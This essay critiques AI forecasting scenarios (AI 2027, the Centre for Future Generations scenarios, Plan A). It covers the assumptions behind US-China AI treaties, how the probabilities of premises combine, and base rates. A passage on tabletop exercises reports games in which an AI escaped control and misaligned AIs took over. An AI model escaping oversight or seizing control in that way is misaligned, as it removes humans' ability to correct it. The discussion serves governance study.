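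A forecaster who simply assumes that inspectors will catch cheats has skipped part of the forecast. A set of exploratory scenarios can assume it in one story and deny it in the next, because the aim is to see what follows, but each story should state its assumption openly and stay consistent with it. Someone who recommends a treaty has to show how governments could get from the present to signing it, and why the attempt is worth the risk of failure, but needn't show that they will probably sign.

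### What the authors say they are doing

*AI 2027* is a forecast, but its two endings have different standing. Its authors wrote the race ending as what seemed most plausible to them. They then returned to the same branching point and wrote the slowdown ending as the most likely way for humans to stay in control from there, though they did not endorse many of the actions in it. The treaty in the slowdown ending is therefore a forecast conditional on OpenBrain slowing down. Since neither ending's treaty is merely hypothetical, both need reasons.

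Readers can also check forecasts against events. In *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo said in July 2026 that events were roughly following the expected path, with governance going better than he expected and alignment a bit worse. Nobody can check the story's treaties yet, because they are set in 2028 and 2029.

The Centre for Future Generations describes its scenarios as "not predictive", and its team considered giving them probabilities but decided against it. The team began with nine yes-or-no questions about the future, such as whether AI can automate AI research, which gave 512 possible combinations of answers. It discarded those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest. One of the nine questions is whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, agree to binding limits on AI development.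 Of the ten published endings, only Licensed Utopia clearly meets that condition. Since nobody claims that the endings are equally likely, this count doesn't give the probability of a treaty.

Switching a treaty on or off like this is a fair way to explore its consequences, but it hides what would cause one. The Centre chose the nine factors to be as independent of one another as possible, so it left out public backlash, for example, partly because a backlash would make a treaty more likely. The Diplomacy story then has to reintroduce public alarm as a baseline assumption.

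The Centre doesn't list verifiability as a factor either. Arms Race and Diplomacy differ in many ways besides inspection, so readers can't tell whether better inspection alone would have saved the deal that Washington refuses. A third version with Arms Race's governments and Diplomacy's inspectors would test this better.

In its background material, the Centre for Future Generations also explains why it considers each scenario plausible, which is a stronger claim than saying the scenario is possible. Calling a scenario plausible is a weaker claim than assigning it a probability, but it still needs reasons.

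### Wise by assumption

The AI Futures Project calls Plan A "a recommendation, not a prediction", but also "plausible enough to aim for". The summary of Kokotajlo's July interview gives "Plan A (or something like it)" a 5–20% chance, slightly higher than the 3–15% that Friedman reports, perhaps because it includes similar deals. Lawfare notes that Kokotajlo has already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan. According to an explainer by the Japanese company Timewell, the authors think the most likely path is Plan D, racing at full speed, at 25–50%.

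According to Astral Codex Ten, the team made America "wise and foresightful by narrative fiat" but required its rivals to behave believably. That division makes sense for a recommendation addressed to the American government, because advice would be pointless if it had to include a prediction that its recipient would ignore it. The team still has to predict what China would do, since the advice isn't addressed to China.

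Friedman objects that a scenario meant to stress-test a policy cannot stipulate the political transformation the policy depends on. The objection is too strong if it covers the president's first decision, because that decision is what Plan A recommends. But a president can't deliver the deal alone, so the scenario has to argue that Congress, the AI companies and later presidents would cooperate, just as it has to for China.

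A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement raises a related problem. A government frightened enough to make this deal with China might take over the AI companies rather than leave superintelligence in private hands. Plan A assumes the fear but keeps the companies private. If the reader is right, the fear that makes the deal more likely also makes it less likely that the companies stay private.

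Kokotajlo responds to doubts about feasibility by arguing that people in Washington know what is politically possible now but are poor at predicting what will be possible once AI has transformed things. That is a good reason not to dismiss Plan A for sounding impossible today, but also a reason to doubt anyone's confidence that politics will move in the plan's favour.

He admits that he considers a major deal with China unlikely, along with any serious slowing of the companies, and that he thinks publishing nearly all research is probably the least likely part. He also regrets that readers find it hard to tell recommendations from predictions. He treats everything outside the main recommendations as a prediction of what would happen if governments adopted them. China's acceptance is therefore a prediction, and the authors should defend it.

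Kokotajlo would now have the United States regulate its own companies first and then ask China to match it, offering concessions in return. He thinks this is more plausible than opening with a summit, because Washington would already have shown that it was willing to make a sacrifice. The drawback is that China might catch up slightly in the meantime.

A recommendation is not bad just because it is unlikely to succeed. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15% and thinks that loss of control is more likely than not in a race. Suppose the risk of catastrophe in a race is 50%, and a campaign raises the chance of a deal from 10% to 12%. The overall risk then falls by 0.7 percentage points, which is a lot for a catastrophe this large. This calculation holds only if a failed attempt does no harm. Kokotajlo argues that a collapsed deal would leave the world at least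 no worse off, since alignment research would have advanced in the meantime. The main reason to doubt this is Davidson's point about the growing stock of chips.

### How premises combine

A branch needs all its premises at once. Suppose there is a 0.7 chance that both governments come to prefer restraint. If they do, there is a 0.6 chance that they can verify it, then a 0.5 chance that they agree on terms, and then a 0.6 chance that the agreement lasts long enough to matter. The chance of the whole branch is

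0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.126

or about 13%, although no single premise is worse than even. These numbers are invented, but the result falls within both ranges for Plan A.

A good story can make it hard to notice that adding a premise never makes a scenario more likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in the coming year. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then break off relations. The second group's average was more than three times as high, even though a break that follows an invasion cannot be likelier than a break for any reason. The invasion supplied a cause, as scenario writers routinely do, and this made the story easier to believe.

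The multiplication above is correct because each probability after the first is conditional on the earlier premises holding. Multiplying separate estimates would be wrong, because one crisis could make several premises more likely at once. In the table, the chance of a crisis is 50%, so each separate estimate is the average of the two columns beside it.

| Premise | Separate estimate | With a crisis | Without a crisis |
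|---|---|---|---|
| Both governments prefer restraint | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| They can verify it | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| They agree on terms | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| The agreement lasts | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| All four | 13% | 46% | 2% |

The true chance is the average of 46% with a crisis and 2% without one, or 24%, nearly double the figure from treating the premises as independent. Almost all of that 24% comes from the worlds with a crisis. A reader of this branch should therefore spend less time on the treaty's clauses and more on whether the crisis would happen and have these effects.

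Dependence between premises can also lower the chance of the whole branch, because agreements that leaders sign in alarm may not last once the alarm fades. If a crisis deal has only a 0.4 chance of lasting and a calm one has a 0.8 chance, the average for that premise is still 0.6, but the chance of the whole branch falls back to 13%.

Multiplying the probabilities of a scenario's premises introduces a bias, because a critic can make any future look improbable by dividing it into enough steps. Ten premises at 0.8 each give about 11%. There may also be several routes to a treaty, in which case some agreement is more likely than any one story about how it happens.

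### Replacing assumptions with tests

RAND researchers led by James Dewar developed assumption-based planning to help the US Army plan for a future it couldn't predict. Planners list the assumptions whose failure would force them to change the plan, then pick out those that could plausibly fail within the period it covers. For each of these, they choose signposts (events that would warn them of failure), shaping actions to help the assumption hold, and hedging actions in case it doesn't.

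For a treaty branch, one such assumption is that inspectors can monitor a data centre without stealing its secrets. A failed trial at a pilot site would be a signpost, funding more pilots would be a shaping action, and preparing a cruder agreement to switch chips off would be a hedge. Plan A has some of these elements. Kokotajlo says if better devices weren't ready, inspectors could begin by confirming by hand that chips are cold and unplugged, though at great economic cost. He also says the team might favour Plan S, the indefinite halt, if it became convinced that agreements can stay stable for decades.

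The AI Futures Project has also run about 100 tabletop exercises, in which people play governments, companies and AIs. Most began a few months before AI automated AI research and covered about a year in six or seven turns. Players were told to do what their character realistically would. The usual result was a race, but in three or four games an AI escaped, and the frightened governments shut down most data centres and began rebuilding under an international consortium. Nobody had told them to cooperate, so the exercises lend some support to the idea that a crisis can produce a deal. Kokotajlo adds that such reversals usually come too late.

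In about ten other games, the organisers told players that Washington and Beijing had already informally agreed to something like Plan A, and left them to work out the details. Outcomes were much better on average, though not always good. In roughly two games the governments capped compute without opening up the research, so alignment made little progress. A new American administration then removed the limits, and misaligned AIs took over.

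These games offer some evidence about what happens after an agreement, but they can't show whether the parties would reach one, because the organisers assumed it. The spontaneous deals didn't test whether agreements last, because the players ran out of time. Some of the other games were part of the research for *AI 2027*, so their resemblance to its plot is weak confirmation. The person playing the AIs often decided whether they were aligned, which largely determined the ending. A more useful series would vary one condition at a time, such as the quality of inspection, and continue through a change of president.

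Base rates provide a check on both stories and games. The United States and the Soviet Union both had the bomb from 1949 and first limited their long-range nuclear forces in 1972. One success in 23 years suggests a chance of about 12% in any three-year period. If the partial test ban of 1963 counts, the wait was 14 years and the chance rises to 20%. A single rivalry is barely a base rate, and the answer depends heavily on what counts as an agreement. But an author who makes this comparison has to explain why AI diplomacy would move faster.

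The recent record is discouraging. President Trump declined President Putin's proposal to keep to New START's central limits for another year, according to the Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START*. Trump said he wanted a new format that would include China.

Forecasting questions let people outside the author's circle estimate how likely a premise is. IAPS's *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development* did this for the premise that the reader of Plan A raised. On average, forecasters gave a 28% chance that a project led by the US government would build AI at a specified advanced level, and subject experts gave 40%. The average 90% confidence interval was wide, from 11% to 61%. Participants also made conditional estimates, such as a 46% chance that the military or intelligence agencies would control such a project if it existed.

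Conditional questions help forecasters estimate how much one premise depends on another. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert expected the number of authoritarian states among the ten largest economies to stay at about two through 2040. If AI progress was rapid, the median estimate of the chance that two large democracies would join them was roughly 25%. Forecasters could similarly estimate the chance that the United States and China sign binding limits on training by 2029, with and without a serious AI accident beforehand. The 3–15% and 5–20% ranges for Plan A come from the people who wrote it, who know it best but also chose its premises. Outsiders' estimates would be a useful comparison, especially if they covered each premise separately.

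### Do race branches have to meet the same standard?

Authors often stipulate the premises of race branches too. In Arms Race, the Centre for Future Generations assumes that both governments see AI as potentially decisive for military superiority and that nobody can verify what anyone else is doing. These realist premises are no more self-evident than the institutionalist ones. Kreps and colleagues treat it as an open question whether advanced AI would transform the nuclear balance or mainly spread destructive capabilities to more people. If it mainly spreads them, winning the race would bring less safety, and the rivals would have more reason to cooperate.

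The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, does argue for the realist side. Like other critics of the nuclear comparison, it says inspectors can't count and cap a general-purpose technology, and it adds that countries really compete over inputs such as compute, chip factories and talent. But inspectors would count compute and chip factories under a compute treaty, so the argument is stronger for talent. The institute also argues that China is behind in several critical areas and so gains by slowing everyone else while it speeds up. That would be a good reason to sign a treaty and cheat if China could, which again depends on verification.

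Predicting that there will be no treaty takes less evidence than predicting one, because a treaty needs both governments and either can continue the race alone. If each were willing to sign with a probability of 0.6, independently of the other, both would be willing only 36% of the time. But the absence of a treaty covers many futures, including a technical plateau, a slowdown by one country and a long stalemate. A story in which the race continues until one side wins a decisive advantage or starts a war is much more specific, and the probabilities of its premises must be multiplied too.

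The Centre's early drafts assumed that a government-backed arms race would end in acute conflict. After outside experts suggested that the rivals might instead settle into a long, measured standoff, the team added Multipolar World as a second ending. Even Plan A, which rates a full-speed race as the most likely path, gives it no more than an even chance.
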